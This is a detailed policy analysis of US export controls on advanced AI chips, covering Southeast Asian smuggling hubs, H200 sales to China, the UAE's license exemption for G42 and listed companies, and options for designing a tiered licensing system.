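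Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has set a limit on this cooperation. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he accepts an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He rejects any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These conditions concern chips made in Malaysia, while the November license requirement governs American chips brought into the country or transferred within it. But Anwar's position suggests that Malaysia will help catch smugglers as long as it does not have to choose between American and Chinese investors.

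Singapore takes a narrower legal position. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that it does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. It has relied on its own laws against fraud and false statements, as in the $390 million server case and the Megaspeed investigation. Police issued a stern warning to a former Megaspeed executive for knowingly giving them inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to Singapore.

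American licenses could help trading hubs prosecute smugglers. A buyer that wants a license has to state in writing who will use the chips and where. If the buyer makes a false statement to a supplier in Singapore, prosecutors there may have a fraud case without having to enforce American law.

Wong has also offered to help the US check companies in Singapore, as the government did for the Megaspeed inspection in June 2025. After the rule came out, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. They also agreed to stay in contact about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

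A license requirement for Singapore may cover less of the chip trade than it seems to. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but that only 1% of the chips were used there. Most of the chips billed to Singapore go straight from the factory to another country. The new requirement depends on where the chips go, so it does not seem to apply when a Singaporean company buys servers in Taiwan and has them delivered to India. If smugglers use Singapore mainly for its companies and bank accounts, BIS needs access to Singapore's corporate records and help from its fraud investigators more than it needs licenses for chips shipped there.

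Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have shown little public sign of comparable enforcement, and Thai officials have mostly discussed investment. These three countries will be a better test than Malaysia or Singapore of whether a license requirement can lead a government to start policing the trade.

### Selling H200s to China

BIS began considering H200 sales to China case by case in January 2026, ten months before it restricted sales to Malaysia and Singapore. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, while the B200 exceeds both.

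BIS requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. It also bars a supplier from sending China more than half as much computing power in a given product as it sells to American customers. The government collects a 25% tariff as well, because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Legal sales should reduce demand for smuggled chips. A Chinese company that can buy H200s openly gets a warranty and technical support, and it does not have to pay a smuggler for taking risks. Smuggling grew after BIS restricted the H20 in 2025, which is some evidence for this. But smugglers have been moving to newer chips, and BIS still presumes it will deny licenses to export B200s to China. Buyers with military ties are also unlikely to get a license. Beijing does not always welcome legal imports either, because it wants Chinese companies to buy from domestic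 chipmakers.

The value of replacing smuggled chips with licensed ones also depends on the purpose of the controls. Licensed sales are better for keeping chips away from the Chinese military, because BIS knows who the buyers are and can refuse the worst ones. But replacing 100,000 smuggled H200s with 100,000 licensed ones would not reduce China's total computing power.

Critics find it inconsistent to restrict partners while selling to the country the restrictions are meant to target. A Singaporean hospital with no American parent now needs a license for an H200, as does an internet company in Shanghai. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement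 is true of the B200, but the H200 is still powerful enough to need a license almost everywhere that BIS worries about.

The two policies are logically compatible, since BIS can license limited sales of an older chip to known Chinese buyers and still try to stop unknown ones from getting newer chips through Malaysia. They are harder to reconcile diplomatically, because Washington is asking Malaysia and Singapore to accept delays and inspections, and to risk penalties, partly to block smuggling of a chip that American companies may sell to China directly.

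The H200 policy appears to be unchanged, since neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor Morrison Foerster mentions it among the main changes in the November rule. If BIS published how many H200s it has licensed for China and how many have arrived, outsiders could judge whether legal sales are large enough to take business away from smugglers.

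## Should the Gulf states face tighter or looser controls?

The case for selling AI chips to the Gulf states is stronger than the case for selling them without licenses. The United States has good reasons to supply rich partners that want to build on American technology, and in 2025 China could not have supplied them instead. But those reasons also support licensed sales, which let BIS set conditions and stop deliveries if a buyer breaks them.

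Since July 2026, BIS has allowed the Emirati government and ten named companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Every buyer in Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman still needs one.

### G42's ties to China

The most important Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the brother of the UAE's president, the country's national security adviser and the chairman of its sovereign wealth fund, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American officials therefore can't decide whether to trust G42 without considering how far they trust the Emirati security services.

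Their main worry has been China. In 2022 US intelligence agencies learned that G42 had given Huawei technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report that Middle East Eye summarized. The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that Huawei had also supplied equipment to G42. The Financial Times report relies on anonymous sources and concerns know-how rather than chips. If it is true, G42 helped improve weapons that China could use against American aircraft.

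In early 2024 G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and it promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Outsiders can check whether a company has sold its stakes more easily than they can find out whether it still shares technology or who its cloud customers are.

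### Large promises and small shipments

In May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its centerpiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". Saudi Arabia made its own deals, mainly through Humain, a new state-backed AI company.

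The numbers in these announcements were much larger than the numbers BIS approved:

| Date | Buyer | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE, including American companies there | Up to 500,000 a year | Preliminary agreement |
| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 | Announced deal |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 | Approved |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 | Approved |
| November 2025 | Humain | 600,000 over three years | Company plan |
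| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No limit | No license needed until April 6, 2027 |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 | Company plan |

The May 2025 figures come from press reports. Particle News reported a limit of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, and BeInCrypto, citing the New York Times, reported that a fifth would go to G42.

Approvals then stalled for six months. US officials feared that China could gain access to the chips, and they debated whether to sell directly to a company owned by Sheikh Tahnoon, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Middle East Eye. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and attached security and reporting requirements, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

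The November approvals probably gave G42 and Humain 35,000 chips each, though reports leave some doubt about whether the companies had to share that number. Just Security says the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. If each company got 35,000, that is about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, which is close to the figure in Humain's October plan for 27,000 chips in 84 megawatts. If the companies had to share, each chip would need almost twice as much power.

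Even G42's approval for 35,000 chips was large by earlier standards. If each chip is counted as a B200, the approval was equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, whereas the diffusion rule's default cap for the whole UAE was 50,000 over three years.

Deliveries came even later. Humain received some of its Nvidia chips in December 2025, while G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size before the July 2026 rule. Humain also buys from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, whose systems began serving customers in Saudi Arabia in August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The controls also cover AMD's most powerful chips, so buying from AMD does not avoid them.

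### What the UAE rule changed

On July 10, 2026, BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) and added it to A:5. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate limits on sensitive goods.

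Most buyers in other A:5 countries can receive advanced chips without a license, but BIS did not give the UAE this privilege. It kept the license requirement for chips going to or within the UAE, including the less powerful data center chips, and exempted buyers on an approved list. The Federal Register sets out three groups of approved buyers:

- **The Emirati government.** Its agencies qualify, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations, contractors and organizations that receive government grants do not.
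- **G42 and Core42.** Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries.** These are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot use its status to buy servers for an unlisted Emirati bank that plans to run them itself.

Companies outside the list still need a license, including Emirati banks and property developers, European cloud companies and most American ones. An American start-up can receive chips in Malaysia without a license under the November 2026 rule if its supplier reports the sale, but it needs a license in the UAE. This is despite BIS considering Malaysia a diversion risk and the UAE a trusted partner.

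A company can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide. BIS says it will judge each request by American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's compliance record.

BIS says that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their status if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define the phrase. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Emirati officials have indicated that American investors will own most of G42. Even then, Sheikh Tahnoon could still control the company through its board or special voting rights.

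The definition could matter outside the UAE too. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, it would appear to qualify for the November 2026 rule's exemption for American buyers in Malaysia and the other four countries.

**MGX**, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, is not on the list. BIS says only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. Morgan Lewis notes that this statement appears in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulations. MGX therefore still needs a license for each transaction, and BIS could refuse one without changing the regulations.

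BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 license applications a year, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Experts told the Wall Street Journal that the change in chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

Much of the rule covers goods other than chips. The Emirati government and the eight American companies, but not G42, can also receive certain military, space and energy goods without individual licenses if they meet the conditions of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The American companies can use the exception to bring in security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal cameras.

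### The other Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman have no approved list. Their governments and American companies operating there need licenses because the November exemption does not cover the Gulf.

| Buyer | License needed in the UAE? | License needed in the other five Gulf states? |
|---|---|---|
| National government agency | No | Yes |
| G42 or Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | Yes |
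| Microsoft, Amazon or another listed American company | No | Yes |
| Other American company | Yes | Yes |
| MGX | Yes, with favorable review | Yes |
| Humain | Yes | Yes |

BIS set a presumption of approval in 2023, but Humain and G42 had to wait until November 2025 for their large approvals. A presumption of approval doesn't set a deadline, so officials can delay an application while they argue about security or use it to bargain over something else.

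Saudi Arabia also has more to lose if Washington becomes less willing to approve chip sales. Hancock reports that the turmoil at Nvidia in November 2026 gave lawmakers new arguments for tighter chip laws, and that Gulf governments worry about slower approvals. A delay would hold up Humain immediately, while G42 can keep buying until April.

Few of these differences are based on public evidence of chip smuggling, which includes no Gulf case. BIS favored the UAE mainly because of the country's military and commercial ties to the United States. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other partners. Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for similar treatment, and each new approved list would let more companies buy chips without a license.

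### Partnership, money and energy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the change in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) as recognition of the UAE's military partnership with the United States. The Biden administration had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the UAE supported the US-Israeli war against Iran that began in February 2026. BIS also has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

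UAE minister of state Saeed Al Hajeri described the decision to grant the new status as recognition of the country's export control system, according to *US eases export controls on UAE* (Ata, 2026). But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that a loyal military partner can still struggle to protect a data center.

Emirati investment is another reason for looser controls. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and under the May 2025 agreement it is to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centers. BIS also says the UAE already has more than $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States. That figure seems far too high, since the Commerce Department's own statistics have put Emirati direct investment in the tens of billions of dollars. It probably includes shares, bonds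 and pledged investments.

Matching investments could help the United States build more data centers of its own. But BIS may have weakened its ability to make the UAE invest as promised. In 2025 Commerce withheld licenses until the UAE acted on its investment pledges. It can now withhold them from MGX and, after April, perhaps from G42, but not from the Emirati government.

The Gulf also has cheap energy and a record of building quickly. Just Security cites a model in which the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center before the war, compared with 24 months in the United States. That two-month lead is useful, but a six-month wartime delay would more than erase it.

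The best argument for license-free sales is that the licensing process worked badly. An American company planning a billion-dollar data center cannot easily order transformers and sign up customers if it does not know whether its chips will arrive this year or next. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule leaves no room for further debate within the administration over companies such as G42, which supporters can count as a benefit. But BIS could have fixed the delays and kept its review by setting a deadline for decisions and publishing standard conditions.

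### Would China fill the gap?

Supporters of looser controls argue that if the United States refuses to sell, Gulf states will buy from China and build their AI industries on Chinese technology. According to BeInCrypto, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that supplying allies would strengthen American technological leadership.

China did not have the chips to do this in 2025. The UAE alone was negotiating for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, while BIS head Jeffrey Kessler put Huawei's total output at no more than 200,000. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Its main model, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of roughly 12,800, or about 0.8 H100s, while a B200 counts as 2.3. Matching 500,000 B200s on this measure would take about 1.4 million 910Cs, seven times Kessler's upper estimate.

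Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which suggests Kessler's estimate was too low. But even if Huawei met that plan and sent every chip to the UAE, leaving none for Chinese developers, the chips would provide less than half the computing power of 500,000 B200s.

Huawei's export offers have been much smaller. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was trying to sell a few thousand older Ascend chips to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and that the UAE had shown no interest. That many chips could run government services or establish Huawei as a supplier, but could not fill a campus like Stargate UAE.

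Chinese demand also suggests that Huawei has few chips to spare. If it had plenty, smugglers would not have been able to sell hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in China. Beijing might still send some Huawei chips abroad for political reasons, but that would leave fewer for Chinese AI companies competing with American ones, which would be a partial gain for the United States.

BIS should check the claim every year against Huawei's output and foreign sales. Gulf investors are also seeking partners outside the US and China. Just Security points to MGX's investment in a data center near Paris with Mistral, a French AI developer, and to the Saudi oil company Aramco's partnership with a French quantum computing firm. But for now, European AI data centers also depend on American chips.

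The threat of Chinese competition is a reason to sell chips to the Gulf states, but not to sell them without a license. G42 and Humain accepted American security conditions in November 2025 because the chips were worth it. They would have had reason to turn to Huawei, a much weaker supplier, only if the conditions or delays had become too burdensome.

### Diversion and Chinese customers

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Elizabeth Warren describes the UAE as a leading transshipment hub with a long history of illicit trade in controlled technology (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Traders there also helped Russia get restricted electronics after 2022. Someone in Dubai would very likely try to do the same with AI chips.

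The UAE rule deals with part of this risk by keeping the license requirement for small traders, so a front company in a Dubai free zone still needs a license to receive H100 servers. The approved companies mostly run large data centers, where American partners would probably notice if hundreds of servers disappeared.

But BIS will have no license records to show how many chips the approved buyers have at each site. The UAE rule does not appear to include a reporting requirement like the one BIS later imposed on sales to American companies in Malaysia. BIS could add one without bringing back licenses, and the reports would make missing chips much easier to detect.

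A Chinese customer using chips in Abu Dhabi is a more likely problem than a G42 employee shipping them to Shenzhen. Warren cites a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had learned from intercepted communications that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms.

In the summer of 2026, Just Security warned that the UAE rule had removed the limits on Chinese remote access, because BIS had imposed those limits through licenses that approved buyers no longer needed. The November 2026 rule closed much of this gap. BIS had stated in July that approval under the UAE rule does not override its separate controls on particular uses and users, and it made the new remote access control one of them. G42 now needs a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

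Smaller customers can fall below that threshold. Thirty-five thousand B200s have a combined TPP of about 1.26 billion, so G42 could rent slightly less than 1% of them to Chinese companies without telling BIS. A license could have banned such rentals. That many chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but they could run an existing model for a military research institute.

A thief might also steal an American model from the data center. Just Security argues that BIS has less legal authority to prevent this now that it cannot attach security conditions to each shipment. This loss of authority may matter little for the American companies on the list, since they have their own reasons to protect their models. It matters more for G42, whose security Washington was still questioning in 2025.

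### Leverage over the United States

A government that hosts a large share of the world's AI computing power could use it to bargain with Washington. Even without seizing anything, it could delay permits, raise electricity prices or demand changes to American policy, and the American companies with data centers there would have a reason to lobby on its behalf.

How much power the UAE gains depends on how much it builds. With as many chips per gigawatt as in the November 2025 approvals, the 5-gigawatt campus could hold about 1.75 million Blackwell chips, or 4 million H100-equivalents. That would be about a fifth of the AI computing power sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. The share will be smaller by the time the campus is finished, because other countries are building too, but it would still be very large for a country of about 11 million people.

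The diffusion rule would have limited this risk by letting each large American cloud company put no more than 7% of its computing power in the UAE. BIS has no such limit now, so Microsoft or OpenAI could put a third of its chips there if it had enough money and electricity.

The United States would keep some leverage. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so the UAE would keep needing new ones from the United States, along with spare parts and software updates. BIS can also remove a company from the approved list. While BIS can still cut off future supply, Just Security goes too far in arguing that Washington has "handed away" control over computing power. The rule did make that control harder to use, because the administration now has to take a public step against a partner, whereas under licensing it could slow deliveries by not acting.

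G42's April deadline is the exception. If BIS defines a "U.S. company" strictly, requiring American control as well as American ownership, it could gain more lasting authority over G42 than licenses gave it. If it accepts a change only on paper, G42 would gain permanent access in return for very little. BIS should publish its definition before the deadline so that G42 cannot negotiate it privately.

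The UAE also has influence through its investments. MGX has backed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers. Chip controls don't address that influence, which is a matter for foreign investment rules.

### Surveillance

The Emirati government has a record of spying on critics. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped it hack the phones of dissidents and journalists. The same year, the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, was a spying tool. Corporate records linked the app to G42. One of ToTok's creators denied that it spied on users.

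Advanced chips could help a government search video, transcribe calls and sort messages on a larger scale. The UAE rule lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive these chips without a license. Those agencies can also receive some goods that the United States controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that exists partly to protect human rights.

Tighter limits on the number of chips would do little to prevent surveillance, which needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. A government can do much of it with older chips or foreign software. Washington could reduce the risk more by setting conditions on use and refusing sales to particular agencies, for example through licenses. BIS would have reduced this risk more by keeping license requirements for the security services than by keeping them for Apple.

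### Attacks on data centers

Data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iran's drones and missiles in the 2026 war, according to Just Security. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in the summer. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video, but satellite images suggest that construction there continued.

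The attacks have changed the economics of building data centers in the Gulf. Just Security assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in building costs excluding computer equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, or $20 million on a $4 billion data center. Under these assumptions, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

Physical attack is a weaker reason for export licenses than theft or rental to China. A missile destroys chips without giving them to an adversary, and the companies that own the data center bear most of the loss. They can insure it, harden it or build elsewhere. The risk becomes a public problem when the US government or important American services depend on Gulf data centers, or when the government feels obliged to defend them. Limiting the share of computing power in any one region or requiring backups elsewhere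 would address that problem, but case-by-case checks on buyers would not.

The war may also limit Gulf demand more than any rule would. Just Security reports that the UAE educated only about 15% of its AI workforce at home, so it has to keep attracting foreigners even though Iran has bombed the country. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize using AI over training new models, and the UAE's AI minister had described his country's buildout as measured and said it would not outpace demand.

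### The Trump family's crypto firm

Critics of the UAE rule also question the motives behind it. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, Emirati officials and companies invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The deal, which Sheikh Tahnoon backed, gave the investors 49% of the company. The public learned of it only a year later.

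In a second deal, MGX used USD1, a stablecoin that World Liberty issues, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that the issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, in this case one dollar. The issuer can invest the dollars it holds and keep the interest, so $2 billion in USD1 would earn about $80 million a year at 4% interest for as long as the tokens stay in use. Two weeks after the deal, the White House agreed to give the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Accountable.US's *NYT Report Renews Fears Trump’s Self-Enrichment Schemes Are Endangering Our National Security*.

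Senator Warren has called the UAE rule corrupt. She says in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) that Trump made $263 million from the sale of the stake.

The administration denies any conflict of interest, saying that Trump's assets "are in a trust managed by his children" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer). BIS attributes the rule to the UAE's defense partnership and its help in the Iran war. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings influenced the decision (republished by ChinaTechNews as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026).

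The trust is a poor defense. Two of the children, Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr., are among the people behind World Liberty, and a trust that passes profits to the president does not remove his interest in the company. The lack of evidence of an improper motive in the rule also means little, because officials would be unlikely to record one there. But the timing does not prove that the UAE bought the decision, because the UAE had been seeking chips for years and the war gave Washington a separate reason to reward it.

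Career staff at Commerce had warned of security risks, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cites three former officials and two other people. In August 2026 Warren asked Commerce for its risk analysis and asked whether the Defense, State and Energy Departments had taken part. Commerce could release a version of the analysis without the intelligence sources. If officials had weighed the staff's objections and found ways to meet them, that would strengthen the case for the rule. It would also give Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states a better idea of how to get the same treatment.

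## How would a tiered licensing system work?

A tiered licensing system gives different groups of countries or companies different terms for buying chips. Its designers must decide how to place countries in tiers, what to limit, and how a country or company can move to another tier.

Following one order through several systems makes the choices easier to compare. Suppose a company orders 20,000 H100s, with a combined score of about 316 million TPP. The chips would fill 2,500 servers, cost about $625 million at the prices in the Supermicro case, and draw about 26 megawatts. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training, they would need about five months. The order is big enough to matter for advanced AI, though companies now plan much larger data centers.

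The buyer could be a Malaysian data center company, an American cloud company in Malaysia, an approved company in the UAE such as G42, or a Saudi company such as Humain.

### Placing countries

Alliance with the United States is a better criterion for deciding where the world's largest clusters should be than for deciding who can buy a few hundred servers. The top tier of the diffusion rule consisted mostly of American allies. Allies share intelligence about smugglers and extradite suspects, and they are less likely to use a large cluster against the United States. But an alliance is weak evidence that local server dealers are honest. BIS's list of diversion risks includes Thailand, a treaty ally, and Brazil, a major non-NATO ally since 2019, as well as Singapore and Malaysia, which have neither status.

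A country's **diversion record** is more directly related to smuggling, but the number of known cases depends partly on how many chips the country imports and how hard anyone looks for smuggling. BIS could correct for this by inspecting a random sample of data centers in each country. If chips were missing from 5 of 50 sites in both Malaysia and the UAE, the two countries would have the same record, even if journalists had written about only one of them. BIS could also exclude cases that the host government uncovered itself, so that governments aren't penalized for investigating.

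**A country's own export controls** are a good basis for promotion to a higher tier because its government can improve them. BIS could ask whether local law covers chips passing through the country, whether customs officers check declarations, and whether prosecutors bring cases. The country groups already record membership in the four multilateral export control regimes, which cover conventional arms, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear goods. Membership shows that a country has a licensing system, but the regimes were not designed to track AI servers.

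BIS has not applied this standard consistently. Brazil now faces a license requirement even though it belongs to the missile regime. The UAE belongs to none of the four regimes, yet BIS moved it into group A:5, describing it in the Federal Register as "a regional leader" in trade controls. That judgment may be right, but other governments cannot tell what evidence would lead BIS to judge them the same way.

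**Chinese ownership of local firms.** Chinese ownership should be assessed for each buyer and not counted toward a country's tier. A country where Chinese companies own many data centers does offer more ways around the controls, but a tier based on the national share would penalize a Malaysian bank for the ownership of other companies. The headquarters test already looks at each buyer's ownership.

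BIS could strengthen the test with an ownership threshold. Under its sanctions rules, the US Treasury treats a company as blocked if blocked people own at least half of it. A similar threshold for chips would cover a Singapore company owned by Chinese individuals, which the headquarters test seems to miss. But buyers could get around it by using stand-in owners or reporting a Chinese stake of 49%, so BIS would still need to check who controls the company.

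BIS would therefore do better to assign countries to tiers based on their own export controls and the results of random inspections, and to assess ownership separately for each buyer. It could consider whether a country is an ally only when deciding on the very largest clusters.

### Limiting a country, a site or a buyer

A cap on each country's total chip imports addresses the worry that a foreign government could gain influence over the United States by hosting a large amount of computing power. One order for 20,000 H100s would have used 40% of the diffusion rule's default cap for a country. Buyers in Malaysia could have received two such orders but not a third, however trustworthy the buyer was.

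Fixed caps also become outdated quickly. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* presented the caps as a three-year roadmap that would make planning easier, but gave no figures for later years because security needs and the AI industry were changing. A company planning in 2026 to install chips in 2028 would not have known the cap for that year.

BIS could avoid some of this with a relative limit, such as the one that ties H200 sales to China to a supplier's American sales. Such a limit grows with production, so BIS does not have to revise it every year. But a foreign buyer cannot calculate it without knowing the supplier's sales, and a year of weak American sales would shrink everyone's allowance.

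A limit on the size of a single installation targets frontier training, which works best with many chips in one place. BIS could then examine only the largest data centers. However, a company could divide 20,000 chips among ten buildings and connect them later, and better methods for training across several sites would reduce the disadvantage of splitting them. The limit also does little against smugglers, who want many small batches of chips rather than a cluster.

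Vetting the buyer deals with smuggling most directly. BIS would ask the Malaysian company who owns it, who its customers are and whether it has a contract for 26 megawatts. A company that passed could then order more chips without a new review each time. But vetting takes skilled staff and favors large companies that can afford lawyers. It also does not prevent too much computing power from accumulating in one country, since several companies that each passed could together build that much there.

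A system with all these aims would need more than one limit. The diffusion rule combined a national cap with company vetting, but vetted companies' chips didn't count toward the cap. BIS could fix that by setting a high ceiling on all advanced chips in a country, including those of vetted companies, and checking buyers for everything below it. The ceiling would affect a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi but not Portugal.

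### The record of validated end users

The United States' main experience with vetting buyers in advance comes from the validated end user program. BIS created it in 2007 for selected civilian companies in China and later opened it to India.

Approvals can become outdated. SMIC, now China's largest chipmaker, was among the first five companies that BIS approved in 2007. In December 2020 the United States put it on the Entity List because of alleged ties to the Chinese military. The original approval may have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but a company's owners, customers and government can all change in thirteen years.

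Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers, faced the opposite problem. In 2023 BIS let them bring American chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories under the program. In August 2025 it announced that this status would expire at the end of the year, and it later gave them annual approvals for 2026 instead. The companies had invested billions of dollars in factories meant to run for decades. If BIS can withdraw validated status on a few months' notice, a data center company has less reason to spend money qualifying for it.

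BIS is still withdrawing special export privileges. Since November 23, 2026, exporters have needed additional licenses to supply three Chinese chipmakers, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

BIS has much less experience with data centers. It appears not to have approved any data center company before it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, so the program's record comes from factories, where an inspector can look for a bus-sized machine. But a vetted data center could rent its chips to the wrong customer without moving them.

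Under BIS's plans, the chips' owner had to apply for vetting, even if other companies owned or guarded the building. BIS could then demand written assurances from those companies. This matters in Malaysia, where a local landlord, a foreign cloud company and a security contractor may share one site. If BIS vetted only the landlord, it would learn little about who used the servers.

A Malaysian company validated under the national authorization in early 2025 could have bought the 20,000 chips without a license. The order would have used half of the company's own allowance and none of Malaysia's.

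The approved list for the UAE is the closest thing to this program now. A company applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The 30-day deadline is short for a decision that could exempt a company from quantity limits. BIS judges requests case by case, whereas the diffusion rule set security standards that every applicant had to meet. Published standards would help a Saudi or Singaporean company prepare and make it harder for a politically connected one to get special treatment.

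### What an agreement with a government can do

BIS can punish a Malaysian company that breaks American rules, but it cannot search a warehouse in Johor or order Malaysian customs officers to open a crate. The Malaysian government can do both. An agreement between governments can therefore secure several things that a license cannot:

- a local law against moving advanced chips out of the country without permission;
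- regular sharing of customs and company records;
- prompt access for American inspectors;
- a local regulator that checks data centers and their large customers.

Days before BIS issued the November rule, Malaysia's government said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of high-performance chips, according to a Reuters report relayed by 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Such a law would let Malaysia regulate chip use without enforcing American rules. Singapore's government has ruled out enforcing other countries' export controls, and Malaysia's has refused to turn away Chinese investors. An agreement that relied on local laws against fraud and false declarations would therefore probably be easier to reach than one that asked either country to adopt American policy.

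The diffusion rule would have rewarded such assurances by doubling the cap, which would have allowed about five orders of 20,000 H100s instead of two. The UAE received much more in 2026, when it gained license-free access. BIS described that access as consistent with the AI cooperation framework that the US and the UAE concluded in May 2025.

These agreements are hard to enforce. If a host government fails to inspect its data centers, the United States has no effective way to sue it. It can slow or stop future chip sales, but that does not remove the chips already delivered. The agreements also offer little protection against misuse by the host government itself. The UAE could promise to police private smugglers and still use its own chips for surveillance, unless the text covered its security agencies.

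The United States makes its chip controls harder to enforce when it ties them to other goals. In October 2025 Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam that included terms on critical minerals, according to ML Strategies, a Washington consultancy. Bargaining over minerals, tariffs and chips together gives each side more to trade, but an American official who wants to punish a breach of the chip rules must then consider whether the United States would lose access to minerals. A separate agreement on chips, with reports due on fixed dates, would be easier to enforce.

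### Moving up and down

Countries have less reason to cooperate if they do not know what they will get in return. The diffusion rule contained no measurable test that Portugal could have met to enter the top tier. The UAE moved up after years of negotiation, military cooperation and investment pledges, which few countries could copy.

A better test would be based on steps that a government can take and an outsider can check. BIS could promise to move Malaysia to a tier with simpler licensing if, for two years, it shared customs data every month, admitted inspectors within a week, and kept the share of missing chips in a random sample below a stated level. BIS would then not have to decide whether Malaysia was a friend.

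Demoting a country has to be faster than promoting it, because smugglers can move thousands of chips in a few weeks. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the November list quickly enough, but the halt in Nvidia shipments to Southeast Asia shows that sudden changes can hurt honest buyers. BIS could apply a demotion only to new orders and keep allowing spare parts for companies that have passed inspections.

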